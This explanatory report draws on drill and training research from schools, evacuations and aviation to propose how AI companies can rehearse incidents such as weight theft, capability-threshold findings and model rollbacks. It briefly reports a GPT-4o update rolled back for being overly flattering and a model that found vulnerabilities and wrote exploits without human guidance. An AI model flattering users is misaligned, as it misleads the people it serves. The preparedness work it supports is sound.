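# Designing AI incident drills and tabletop exercises from the evidence on emergency drills

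## What drills and tabletop exercises are, and what AI companies say they rehearse

In an emergency exercise, people rehearse how they would respond to an event that has not happened. Schoolchildren practise leaving a burning building, airline crews handle engine failures in simulators, and hospitals and city governments rehearse their responses to floods and epidemics. Organisers run exercises to train the people who would have to respond and to find out whether the plan works, and these two aims can conflict.

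Companies that build the most capable AI systems have begun to rehearse for emergencies. Those they have in mind include the theft of a model, discovering that a model can do something dangerous, and having to stop a system that many people are using. Researchers have studied fire drills, school lockdown drills, pilot training and disaster exercises for decades, but almost nobody has measured whether rehearsals at AI companies work. Anyone designing one therefore has to rely on evidence from other fields, and which evidence applies depends on the kind of exercise.

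### Forms of exercise

The standard American terms for exercises come from the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA separates exercises in which people talk from those in which they act.

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants say what they would do as a scenario unfolds, without operating any real system. At an AI company, the head of security, a lawyer, a research lead and a press officer might be told that a large, unexplained transfer of data left the company's servers overnight. They then work out who would investigate, who would call the authorities and who could order the servers offline. An afternoon of this costs little and quickly reveals disagreements about who has authority, but it doesn't test whether the command that takes the servers offline works.

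A drill is hands-on practice of one procedure. For example, an engineer might be timed revoking every credential that opens a particular store of files, or office workers might leave their building when the alarm rings. Drills suit actions that people must perform quickly and in a fixed order.

In a functional exercise, staff respond to a simulated event using their real tools and channels. For example, the organisers might send the on-call engineer a mock alert that a released model is helping users break into hospital networks. The engineer pages colleagues through the real paging system, they gather in the real incident channel, somebody decides to withdraw the model, and the team prepares the withdrawal but does not carry it out. The exercise covers the links between procedures, which a drill leaves out.

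The full-scale exercise, FEMA's largest type, also moves real people and equipment and usually involves several organisations. For example, an AI company could actually replace a deployed model with an earlier version in one region while its cloud provider, some large customers and a government contact play their own parts. Few organisations can afford to do this often, and a mistake can cause the outage the exercise was meant to simulate.

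Some roles and terms are common to all of these exercises. A facilitator leads the discussion in a tabletop exercise. In exercises where participants act out their response, FEMA has controllers steer events. Evaluators watch and record what participants do, without taking part. An inject is new information that the organisers give participants partway through, such as a call from a journalist with a screenshot or the news that the logs for the crucial night are missing. A good inject forces a decision that participants would rather postpone. The incident commander alone has authority to direct the response, in real incidents as well as in rehearsals. Afterwards the group holds an after-action review, a structured discussion of what happened, why, and what to change.

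Organisers also choose how much to tell people beforehand. In a no-notice drill, they keep the time secret but may announce as soon as it starts that it is a drill. In a deceptive drill, they lead participants to believe the emergency is real. People often confuse the two, but the difference greatly affects how much harm a drill can do.

### Three AI emergencies

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's filters or monitoring. Because theft leaves the original in place, staff may notice it late or never be certain it happened, and they cannot get the copy back. Developers do not expect to keep out every attacker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the Claude developer's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, described a security standard meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists,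 corporate spies and most other attackers. The standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or roughly ten non-state groups with similar resources. The company reasoned that the models in question should not add much to what these attackers could already do. That reasoning holds only if the capability tests behind it are right, and a company that accepts some chance of a successful theft has good reason to rehearse what it would do in the hours afterwards.

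The second emergency begins inside the company, when test results suggest that a model has crossed a capability threshold. This is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer has said it will strengthen safeguards or stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels. A model reaches "High" for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, and OpenAI has promised to halt further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards. Staff compile test scores into a report, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews it and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. OpenAI describes the finding that a model has crossed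 a threshold as a holistic judgement, so the scores alone do not determine it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit and a panel of experts grade AI companies on safety, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model has already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser. The model also wrote working exploits for them without human guidance.

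The third emergency is a running system that somebody has to stop. The most extreme response is to switch everything off. A company can also disable one function, such as web browsing, limit how much each user may do, or carry out a rollback, which means replacing the deployed model with an earlier version. The reason may be a problem with the model, people misusing it, or something outside the company. The same index reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos, suspended within days of its public release in June 2026, citing national security. A company that had rehearsed only for technical faults would have been unprepared for that order, because the government made the decision and the company's time to respond began when the letter arrived.

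### What the companies have promised

OpenAI included safety drills in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023. Item 10 of the change log for Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, begins "Deprioritize safety drills". OpenAI explained there that it was turning to "a more durable approach of continuously red-teaming" and assessing its safeguards. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.

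Replacing drills with red-teaming has advantages, especially for a company that updates its models every few weeks. A drill tests the company on one day of the year, while red-teaming can accompany every release and provides evidence about the safeguards meant to prevent harm. But although a red team may show that a filter fails, it does not show whether the person with authority to withdraw the model answers the phone on a Sunday night, or whether the deputy believes that she may act alone. Red-teaming also leaves out the framework's own emergency procedure. If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, the Safety Advisory Group can process a report on a fast track, and its chair should coordinate with OpenAI's leadership on an immediate reaction. Drills are meant for procedures like this, which people must carry out under time pressure, but the framework has no provision for rehearsing it.

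OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers incidents in more detail than the company's earlier document but does not mention drills or exercises. It describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan in which staff detect a possible incident through monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. They rate its severity and notify the right teams, response teams investigate and contain it, and the company then works out whether it must report to the authorities. The company may hold a retrospective "if needed". The framework also refers to a separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan, and a theft of weights could plausibly trigger both plans at once. Staff could use a two-hour tabletop exercise to settle which plan governs and whose commander is in charge.

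Anthropic took a similar step in version 2.2 of its policy, in force from May 2025. Under the heading "Readiness", it undertook to develop internal procedures for incident scenarios and named three: pausing training because a model has reached a capability threshold, responding to a security incident involving model weights, and responding to severe jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) or vulnerabilities in deployed models, if necessary by restricting access. These correspond closely to the three emergencies above. The item ended, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios." This commitment was unusually direct, but it did not specify the frequency or form of the exercises and included no promise to publish anything about the results.

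Anthropic removed the sentence from version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version lists seven governance measures, including a responsible officer, channels for reporting noncompliance and a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures, but it does not list readiness for incidents. The change log describes the new version as a comprehensive rewrite, does not list the removal, and refers readers to a separate post for the reasoning. Anthropic (2026) has since summarised three further updates, up to version 3.3 of 26 May. They concern the definitions of two capability thresholds, the powers of an oversight trust and the timing of risk updates, and the summaries do not mention exercises.

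Anthropic may still rehearse its procedures for protecting model weights and responding to safety incidents, but its main public safety policy no longer promises that it will. The outside reviewers who check the company against that policy therefore have no such promise to check. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic explained that it wanted to limit the document to its most central measures and deal with legal requirements elsewhere. One of the other documents is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published for a Californian transparency law that came into force on 1 January 2026. Anthropic says this framework covers both kinds of procedure.

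The most specific public question about drills is question 31 of the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), which gave companies a list of emergency capabilities to tick. One was "at least one full live emergency response drill/simulation in the past 12 months". Others were a written emergency plan with a named incident commander and a 24/7 duty roster, and the ability to roll back a deployed model worldwide within 12 hours, tested in the past year. In the comment field, Anthropic referred readers to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which at that time still included a promise to run exercises.

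The Future of Life Institute (2025) compiled evidence on incident reporting at eight companies, and only the entry for Z.ai, a Chinese developer, recorded a live drill. Z.ai also reported a tested rollback and a named commander. In the published extract of its answer, OpenAI described escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations, but did not mention a drill. It also cited a real case in which it rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model after finding that the model had become overly flattering.

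A real rollback is in one respect better evidence than a rehearsal, because it shows that the mechanism works under live conditions. But excessive flattery is a mild fault, nobody was hiding it, and the earlier version was safe to restore. Z.ai's answer is only a tick against a statement. It gives no scenario, list of participants or result, and "drill/simulation" could mean anything from a functional exercise to a meeting. A company that reports a drill may also be weak in other areas of safety. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute credited Z.ai with some meaningful incident-response infrastructure but gave it D- overall, partly because it had published no safety framework.

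Companies seem to have scaled back promises on more than drills. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' published frameworks against a set of criteria, finds that some commitments appear to have weakened over time without clear justification. The gap between the best scores and the median is widest in risk governance, meaning who decides and who checks. There, a company that matched the best score any developer had reached on each criterion would get 75%, while the median company gets 20%. The review suggests the gap may be so large because governance practices can draw on precedents from other industries, whereas analyzing risks from frontier AI may need methods that do not yet exist. If so, exercises should be among the easier things to improve, because other industries have long known how to run them.

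### Rehearsing the political aftermath

Published commitments are an imperfect guide to what AI companies do in practice, and the best recent account of that is a news article. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, published by Axios, Curi (2026) wrote that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, internet access or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

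OpenAI confirmed part of this. A spokesperson told Curi that the company "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through" a range of scenarios, and added that it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. As the spokesperson described them, these are tabletop exercises, so OpenAI still rehearses in some form eighteen months after it made drills a lower priority. The spokesperson did not say that teams get hands-on practice of any procedure. Anthropic declined to comment.

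The planning described in the article is mostly political. It includes red-teaming of worst cases, but it focuses on educating members of Congress, and executives want to shape the laws that American leaders would turn to after a disaster. This is sensible for a company and gives lobbyists and press officers practice, but it does not prepare the engineer who has to cut off an attacker's access. The article may leave out technical rehearsals because Curi set out to report on fear of a public revolt, and companies also have security reasons to keep quiet about them. Still, on the public record, one major developer has confirmed discussions and another has reported a live drill in a survey, but neither has published what an exercise found.

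### How far the evidence from other drills reaches

Most research on drills concerns simple physical actions, such as leaving by the nearest exit, locking the door or keeping out of sight. The participants are often children. There is usually one right thing to do, and an observer can see whether people did it and how quickly. In an AI incident, by contrast, specialists have to decide from incomplete evidence whether anything has happened.

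Once somebody has decided how to respond to an AI incident, much of the remaining work is procedure, such as revoking credentials in a set order, paging the incident commander, or starting a rollback. Findings about how people learn a sequence of steps, and how quickly they forget steps they seldom use, should apply to these tasks reasonably well because they reflect general features of memory. Research on false alarms should also carry over. If anything, it applies with more force, since an engineer on call may see more alerts in a week than a school hears in a year. People can also suffer when organisers convince them that a danger is real, and this should hold for AI drills too. The amount of harm may differ, because an adult who believes that a file has been stolen is in a different position from a child who believes that a gunman is in the corridor.

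Exact figures from other fields for how often to drill are less reliable. A study may find that people remember a procedure for a certain number of months, but an AI company replaces its models, tools and teams in that time, while a school's exits stay where they are. An engineer can perfectly remember a rollback procedure that no longer works. Intervals taken from other fields are therefore better treated as upper limits.

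Fire and lockdown drills help least with the judgement that comes before the procedure. Leaving a building for a false alarm takes twenty minutes, but withdrawing a model for one interrupts every business that relies on it, and pausing a training run can be expensive too. The person in charge of a real incident will therefore be tempted to wait, which a fire drill never reproduces. An exercise that always ends with the model switched off would teach participants that switching it off is easy. Thieves, unlike a fire, can also adapt to the response, and may be reading the channel in which the company discusses it. Cockpit crews, hospital teams and disaster managers are closer comparisons for these decisions, because they are adults who must agree under pressure on what is happening. Designers of AI exercises should generally follow the evidence from cockpit crews and hospital teams where it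 conflicts with the evidence from school drills.

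## How people learn an emergency procedure and how long they keep it

Lockdown drills in American schools offer an unusually detailed record of people learning an emergency procedure. During a lockdown, people in a classroom lock the door, turn off the lights, move out of sight, keep quiet and don't answer knocks. Researchers can go from room to room and record which steps each class got right, but few have done so. *School Active Shooter Drills* (National Academies, 2025) found four studies of how well people carry out such a procedure, two of them from the same school district.

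### Four studies of lockdown skill

Only one of the four studies had a control group. In *Effects of an intruder crisis drill on children's knowledge, anxiety, and perceptions* (2007), Elizabeth Zhe and Amanda Nickerson randomly assigned 74 pupils in grades four to six to either a training session and drill lasting thirty minutes in all or, according to Education Week's *Report Roundup* (2007), an origami lesson. The trained pupils did better on five multiple-choice questions about the procedure and were no more anxious than the others. During the drill they all moved their desks to a safe place in under two minutes, but no classroom stayed silent for the full seven minutes. Children of that age know how to be quiet, so they presumably had trouble staying quiet for that long.

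Dickson and Vargo (2017) trained 32 kindergartners in Texas, who at first could not complete any of the steps. The children needed five to seven training sessions to get about 80% of the steps right. They stayed at that level for three more drills without a refresher, but those drills covered only about a week. The researchers ran two or three drills a week, far more than most workplaces would accept.

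The other two studies followed a large urban district in central New York, where the criminologist Jaclyn Schildkraut and her colleagues introduced one standard procedure in 30 schools. In *Lockdown Drills* (Schildkraut, 2022), the principal announced each drill over the intercom, and researchers and school security officers then checked whether each classroom had locked the door, turned off the lights, kept everyone out of sight and not answered a knock. Before training, 27.7% of classrooms got all four steps right. After one training session, 54.4% did. *Can School Lockdowns Save Lives?* (Schildkraut, Greene-Colozzi and colleagues, 2023) extended the observations to four years. The share reached 81.1% at the fourth drill after the training and stayed near 80% for the next five, so about one classroom in five still missed at least one step.

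Training may explain less of the first jump than these figures suggest, because the announcement changed at the same time. Schildkraut, Nickerson and Vogel give the wording of both announcements in the notes to a paper that uses the same survey data. The first said only that this was a lockdown and a drill. The second began "Lockdown! Locks, lights, out of sight!", which reminded people of three of the four steps just as they had to perform them. The researchers did not try the new announcement without the training, so nobody can separate the two effects. An AI company can copy the idea with almost no effort by writing the first few actions into the alert sent to the on-call engineer.

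The later gains are also hard to interpret. Raptor Technologies' *Effective Safety Drills*, a software vendor's write-up of a talk by Schildkraut, says that during the pandemic teachers split each class into four groups. In each drill, only one group moved to the safe corner while the rest watched from their desks. A quarter of a class is easier to hide than a whole one, and the rise to 81.1% came in the school year that began in autumn 2020. The write-up also mentions refresher training by video, whereas the National Academies committee thought the skill had lasted without further training. The schools also discussed each drill afterwards and received feedback on their mistakes. The study is therefore stronger evidence for drills with feedback, and perhaps some reteaching, than for drills alone.

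### Why people need instruction as well as practice

Schildkraut's team also asked pupils in the district whether they agreed with the statement "I know what to do". According to the National Academies, agreement did not change significantly after a "drill as usual" but rose after formal training and another drill. The second drill may explain some of that rise, and feeling prepared is different from being able to act. Still, the result is consistent with a survey of 1,020 American teachers, in which 47% of those who had been through an active-shooter drill that year felt better prepared as a result and 50% felt neither more nor less prepared.

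Instruction and practice teach different things. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) separates declarative knowledge, which is knowing facts such as the order of steps, from procedural knowledge, which is being able to carry out those steps. A novice cook may have memorised a difficult recipe and still be unable to prepare it under time pressure. A talk or a written runbook supplies the facts and can also explain the reason for each step, which people need to know when an incident doesn't match the runbook. For example, someone who knows that restarting a server can destroy evidence will hesitate before restarting a machine the runbook doesn't mention.

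People who practise without instruction can rehearse a mistake many times if nobody corrects it. Dickson and Vargo used a method called behavioural skills training, in which a trainer explains the steps, demonstrates them, has people practise and corrects them. *Behavioral Skills Training in Portuguese Children With School Failure Problems* reviews attempts to find out which parts of the method matter. In one of them, Yeaton and Bailey trained guards to teach children to cross the street, and found that rehearsal, feedback and praise were all necessary and that single components worked less well. *Should We or Shouldn't We?*, a book chapter on lockdown drills, summarises a similar result from earthquake education in Israel, where older primary-school children who had both lectures and drills knew the most.

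Schildkraut reports that training was especially important for school employees who do not teach, because they often miss drills. Janitors and kitchen staff had kept working through the early drills. Training helped teachers feel better prepared for emergencies they never practised, but made no significant difference for those they already drilled regularly. The equivalent groups at an AI company are probably the lawyer on call, the press officer and the contractors who answer customers at night. They are easy to leave out of an engineering drill, but may be the first to encounter a real incident.

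### The arithmetic of a chain of steps

Even when the success rate on each step is high, the chance of getting every step right can be low. If mistakes on different steps are unrelated, that chance is the product of the separate rates. REL West's *School Lockdowns and Drills* (2021), a research digest for educators, gives the rates after the first training session in Schildkraut's district, and Raptor Technologies gives them for the first and sixth drills. The row for independent mistakes shows the product of the four rates above it.

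| Share of classrooms | First drill, before training | After one training session | Sixth drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked the door | 87% | 89% | 88% |
| Turned off the lights | 58% | 85% | 97% |
| Stayed out of sight | 55% | 71% | 97% |
| Did not answer the knock | about 60% | 91% | 98% |
| All four, if mistakes were independent | 17% | 49% | 81% |
| All four, as observed | 28% | 54% | 83% |

If mistakes on the four steps were independent, the share of classrooms with a perfect drill after the training session would be 0.89 × 0.85 × 0.91 × 0.71 = 0.49. (The National Academies' rounder figures, about 85% for three steps and 71% for staying out of sight, give 44%.) The observed share was higher, at 54.4%, so a class that missed one step was more likely to miss another. If mistakes had overlapped as much as possible, every failing class would have been among the 29% that stayed visible, and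 71% of classrooms would have had a perfect drill. The observed share is much closer to the 49% expected under independence. Nearly half of all classrooms got something wrong, so retraining a few of them would not have solved the problem.

Locking the door, which Schildkraut calls the most important step, produced the most surprising result in the table. Classes did it better than the other three steps before training but worse than them by the sixth drill, because the others had improved and it had hardly changed. When practice improves every step but one, the cause may not be memory. Perhaps some teachers had no key, or some locks were broken. Similarly, an engineer who fails to revoke a credential in three consecutive drills may lack permission to do it, in which case a fourth drill will not help.

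Incident response usually involves more steps than a lockdown. If it takes six steps, people get each one right 90% of the time, and mistakes are independent, only 53% of responses (0.9⁶) will be free of error. To reach 90% overall, people would have to get each step right more than 98% of the time, and the lockdown studies suggest that training alone seldom achieves this. Changing the procedure is easier. If a second person checks each step and catches half of the mistakes, the share of error-free responses rises to 74%. Reliably automating two of the six steps instead would raise it to 66%. Many flawed responses will still succeed because somebody notices a missed step and goes back to it. That works for an unsent notification but not for a log that the system has already overwritten, so steps that can't be done late should be the first to get a second person.

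### How fast the skill fades

*The Future of Evacuation Drills* (Gwynne, Amos and colleagues, 2020) found only limited evidence that the training benefits of evacuation drills last. Better data on forgetting come from medicine, the military and the laboratory. A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that people lose more of a skill the longer they go without using it, but Tatel points out that most of the studies available to earlier reviewers covered only days or weeks.

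*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the published successor to Tatel's dissertation, pools 1,344 results from 457 reports, many of them with longer gaps. Without using the skill, people lost half of their gain in accuracy from training after about 6.5 months, and half of their gain in speed after about 13 months. Someone who last practised nine months ago may therefore still work quickly but make many more mistakes, which is risky for someone with administrator rights. If the loss is steady, a quarter of the gain in accuracy is gone after a little over three months.

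These averages describe skills with a physical component, such as operating equipment or performing a medical procedure. Typing commands into a terminal also has a physical component, but the hard part is remembering which commands to type and in what order. In workplace training, according to *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, decay was greater for tasks with heavier mental demands and for closed-loop tasks, which have a definite beginning and end. Most incident procedures have both features and may fade faster than the average. The same analysis associated complex tasks with only modest decay, which seems to conflict with the finding on mental demands. One possible reason is that a test of a complex task takes longer, so people relearn part of it during the test. In a real incident, harm to the company could continue while an engineer relearned the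 procedure.

A first aid qualification does not guarantee that someone still has the skills. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in them. Results over shorter periods are better. Hospital staff who rehearse for mass-casualty incidents involving children have often kept their gains for up to six months. However, this finding comes from 17 observational studies with a high to very high risk of bias, and many lost participants before the follow-up. If those who dropped out had forgotten the most, the studies overstate how much staff retained.

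The spacing of sessions also matters, and scores at the end of a course can mislead trainers about which spacing works best. Nursing students who learned cardiopulmonary resuscitation in four sessions did better at the end of the course if the sessions were a day or a week apart than if they were one or three months apart. But psychologists have long found that people remember more when they spread practice out. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025) found a small to medium benefit for mathematics. It also describes the testing effect, which is that people retain material better if they recall it than if they study it again. A drill in which the engineer has to remember the next step should therefore help the engineer remember it better than rereading the runbook would, although the runbook should be at hand in a real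 incident.

Researchers know far less about how teams forget. In *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2025) found 67 papers published since 2012 on skill decay in individuals and three on teams. In their own experiment, they taught 81 students, in teams of three, to respond to a simulated oil-rig explosion. Within the team, each student controlled the rig workers, the helicopters or the boats, but each also practised alone with all three. The training took five hours over two days, and the students came back an average of 73 days later.

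Teams that went straight into a joint mission scored 93 points (45%) lower than at the end of training. Teams whose members first played one mission alone, which took at most ten minutes, scored 35 points (15%) lower. The experiment was small, with 10 teams in the first condition and 17 in the second, and part of the difference is that the second group had warmed up. Nobody gets a warm-up before a real emergency, so a company that wants the benefit has to provide it in advance, for example at the start of each on-call shift. The experiment does not show whether the effect of ten minutes' practice would last through a week on call.

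The New York schools' experience fits these rates of forgetting fairly well. State law requires four lockdown drills a year, and in a later article Schildkraut wrote that classes did worse on certain steps in the first drill of each school year, after the summer, but quickly recovered in the next ones. Classes seem to lose some skill over a gap of two or three months, which one drill can restore.

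### What an AI company can drill to a standard

Tabletop exercises suit the judgement calls in an AI incident better than drills do, but the procedural steps around those calls hardly vary between incidents. A company can write down what counts as doing each step correctly and have an observer check it, as the researchers did when they knocked on classroom doors. The following standards are a proposal, and each company would have to adjust the times.

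| Step | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Page the responders | The person on call or the deputy answers within five minutes, including at night |
| Name the incident commander | Everyone in the response gives the same name when the observer asks |
| Move to a backup channel | All responders join, and nobody goes on discussing the incident in the old channel |
| Preserve the logs | A copy exists where the suspect accounts cannot delete it, before anyone restarts a machine |
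| Revoke credentials | The observer tries the old credential and it fails |
| Notify the fixed list | Legal, security and communications staff each confirm that they have the message |

Using the backup channel may be the hardest step because, like the silence that pupils found hard, it has to be kept up. People can join in a few seconds, but they must then stay off the old channel for as long as the incident lasts, and one message there is enough to inform an attacker who is reading it. An observer should therefore watch this step throughout the drill instead of ticking it off at the start.

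New responders need an explanation of the steps and the reasons for them, a demonstration, and then practice with correction until they complete two runs in a row without errors. The lockdown studies suggest allowing for four to seven attempts. Because accuracy fades quickly, a reasonable starting point after that would be a ten-minute solo run at the start of each on-call week and a team drill every three months. Several short sessions are better than one long annual session because people retain what they learn for longer when practice is spaced out, and because busy people are more likely to attend. When the company changes its paging tool or credentials system, responders should practise again immediately rather than wait for the next scheduled session.

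Staff turnover can weaken a team's readiness more than forgetting does. If five people on a rota of twenty are replaced each year, five of the twenty have never practised just before an annual drill. If an incident then calls on four people at random, there is a 72% chance that at least one of them has never practised. With quarterly drills, usually only one person on the rota is unpractised just before each drill, and the chance falls to 20%. A company can reduce it to zero without extra team drills by requiring each new responder to complete the procedure without errors before their first shift.

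## What carries over from practice to a real emergency, and how realistic practice must be

A responder who gets every step right in a drill may still do badly in a real incident, which comes unannounced and rarely resembles the drill. The main reason to train people with drills is transfer, meaning that what they practised carries over to a real emergency. Researchers know much less about transfer than about how people perform in drills. The National Academies committee, for example, did not review whether school drills save lives.

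### Why transfer is hard to measure

The ideal experiment would train some organisations, leave others untrained and compare how they handled real emergencies, but it would take a very long time. Suppose practice raises the share of incidents that companies handle well from 60% to 80%, which would be a large effect. Researchers would need about 80 incidents at companies that practise and another 80 at companies that don't to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual level of statistical significance. If twelve AI developers each had one serious incident a year, collecting those 160 incidents would take more than thirteen years.

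Researchers therefore study real emergencies afterwards or watch people in drills. According to *Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications*, most evidence on how evacuees make decisions comes from unannounced drills and from people who witnessed real incidents. Witnesses forget, and those who made the worst decisions may not have survived to be interviewed. Drills avoid both problems but involve no danger. *Avoid All the Competitive Ones*, which studied how 124 adults behaved in a routine fire drill near Seoul, cautions against treating their responses as equivalent to behaviour in a real evacuation.

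Gwynne and colleagues describe an evacuation drill as a model of an emergency. Like any model, it leaves things out, and its credibility depends on what they are. A drill without smoke can still teach people the route to the exit, as long as smoke would not change the route. But in 2001, office workers in New York were holding drills that stopped at the door to the stairs, so the drills taught them nothing about the stairs.

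### The drills at the World Trade Center

The attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 is one of the best-documented real emergencies involving people who had taken part in drills. *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (Averill, Mileti and colleagues, 2005) reports on telephone interviews with 803 survivors, conducted for NIST, the US standards agency that investigated the disaster. Two-thirds of the survivors had taken part in at least one fire drill in the previous year. Organisers had told 93% of these people where the nearest stairwell was, but 82% of those shown a stairwell had not entered it during the drill. About half of all the survivors had never used a stairwell in the towers before that day. A 1973 city law prohibited employers and building managers from requiring people to enter the stairs during a drill.

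The stairs had an unusual layout that people could discover only by using them. At certain floors, people had to leave the stairwell, walk along a corridor that could be more than 100 feet long with several right-angle turns, and rejoin the stairs. One survivor recalled that everyone stopped before these corridors to make sure they were going the right way, and worried that the door would lock behind them. Averill and colleagues concluded that people were inadequately prepared for the corridors and that confusion sometimes delayed them. Walking down the stairs once beforehand would have prevented most of that confusion.

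A second survey found an even larger gap between attending a drill and practising an evacuation. *The World Trade Center evacuation study* (Gershon, Magda and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 1,444 people who had evacuated the towers. Eighty percent had taken part in a fire drill in their building, but only 10% had ever entered a stairwell during one, and only 6% had ever left the building. Only 20% knew what to do when the alarm sounded. Sixty percent did not believe their fire safety training had prepared them to evacuate, but in the NIST interviews, at least 60% of trained survivors in each tower called their training somewhat or very helpful. These results are compatible, since training can help and still leave people unprepared.

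Gershon and colleagues also came close to a direct test of transfer. They scored each person out of ten for knowledge of the building and experience of emergencies, including fire drills, and found no association between the score and how quickly people started to leave or how long they took to get out. Members of company fire safety teams scored higher but tended to leave later, presumably because they had to get others out first. Adjusting for this in the analysis of how long people took to get out still showed no association. However, the average score was only 3.3, so the survey included few well-prepared people whose speed could have shown a benefit. The result is better evidence that these drills achieved little than that drills in general achieve little.

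The employer's arrangements seem to have mattered more. Gershon and colleagues asked respondents whether someone was responsible for getting everyone out, whether there was a plan for a head count, and whether managers and co-workers took part in drills. Compared with people whose employers scored extremely low on such questions, those whose employers scored high had about three times the odds of starting to leave quickly in the north tower and more than twice the odds in the south tower. Both estimates are very uncertain, and respondents rated their employers after the event, so a smooth escape may have improved their opinion. Still, half the respondents said they left partly because someone told them to, so a clear instruction from a colleague plausibly did more than their own knowledge of the building.

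Some people survived the attack on the World Trade Center by not following instructions. The first plane hit the north tower at 8:46. At about 9:00, an announcement in the south tower told people that their building was secure and they could return to their offices. The second plane hit that tower three minutes later. By then, most of its eventual survivors had started to leave, many of them by lift. Averill and colleagues estimated that these early departures and the use of lifts saved roughly 3,000 lives. Some survivors recalled "do not use elevators" as part of the evacuation procedure. The rule is sensible in most fires, but the south tower was not yet on fire and its lifts were working, so some survivors would have died if they had followed it.

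People draw different lessons even from a real emergency. About one in six survivors of the 2001 World Trade Center attack had also been in the towers during the 1993 bombing. Of two who were on floors in the 70s, one left quickly because they had reacted too slowly in 1993, while the other stayed longer because their experience that year suggested waiting for directions.

### Pilots who know what is coming

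Unlike the office workers, airline pilots practise the actions themselves, in simulators. But regulations require standard scenarios for the checks they must pass, so they often know what will go wrong. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a study prompted by fatal crashes in which pilots had not applied skills they had learned in training. Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots simulated emergencies that they had practised before. Other aviation researchers have since cited the study as evidence that pilots who learn skills through predictable scenarios can use them in a similar test, but may not manage to in a real emergency, which is usually unexpected and partly new.

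One reason is that startled pilots can discard well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind, according to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. Another is that pilots in predictable practice don't have to work out what has gone wrong. If the instructor announces an engine failure, they practise only the response to it.

To test whether less predictable practice helps, researchers in the Netherlands had twenty airline pilots fly a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, which behaves differently from an airliner. If one engine fails, the other pushes the aircraft round and rolls it to one side, and below a certain speed the pilot can no longer correct this with the controls. Each pilot flew 14 practice runs with engine or rudder failures, about half an hour in total. Ten heard in advance what would fail and how to respond, and repeated the same run several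 times. The other ten heard only that something would fail. The type of failure, its timing, the side it affected and the wind kept changing, and these pilots got the explanation after they had tried to deal with the failure.

All twenty pilots then flew from an unfamiliar airport with a short runway. One engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, but only two of the ten with predictable practice did. Four of the other eight lost control in the air. Three pilots in the predictable group had added power when they lost control of the roll, which made the problem worse. They had practised the response to a failed engine many times but apparently had not understood why it worked.

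Varied practice probably helps because it makes people find the feature that matters. If the wind, the timing and the side all change from run to run, only the relation between speed, power and control stays the same, and pilots can use it in situations they have never seen. Mixing types of failure also forces them to choose a response each time instead of repeating the last one. Mixing different kinds of mathematics problems has the same effect, because pupils have to decide which method applies before using it.

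In another test, the airspeed indicator slowly began to show too low a speed, a fault that neither group had practised. The pilots with varied practice did not identify it significantly faster or find it easier to understand. The principle they had learned about uneven thrust did not make them better at handling surprises in general. An AI company therefore can't run a few surprising exercises about power cuts and expect its staff to be ready for a stolen model. It has to practise the kinds of incident it expects, with variations.

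The experiment was small, and the test came shortly after the practice. The final emergency was also simulated, so the experiment shows only that skills carried over from one simulated flight to a harder one. But the difference was large, and the change that produced it required no extra flying time.

### Two kinds of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an exercise resembles the real event. An exercise can resemble it in sights and sounds, such as smoke, sirens and a convincing control room, or in the decisions people have to make, with the same missing information and the same consequences of being wrong. Organisers often think of the first kind when they ask for realism, perhaps because visitors can see it.

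Both groups in the Dutch experiment used the same equipment, which simulated a light propeller plane but had a main display like that of a Boeing 747 and an engine display like that of a small business jet. One group did much better because of what the pilots had to decide during practice, since the sights and sounds were the same for both. This does not show that physical realism is useless, because all the pilots practised in a moving cockpit with working controls.

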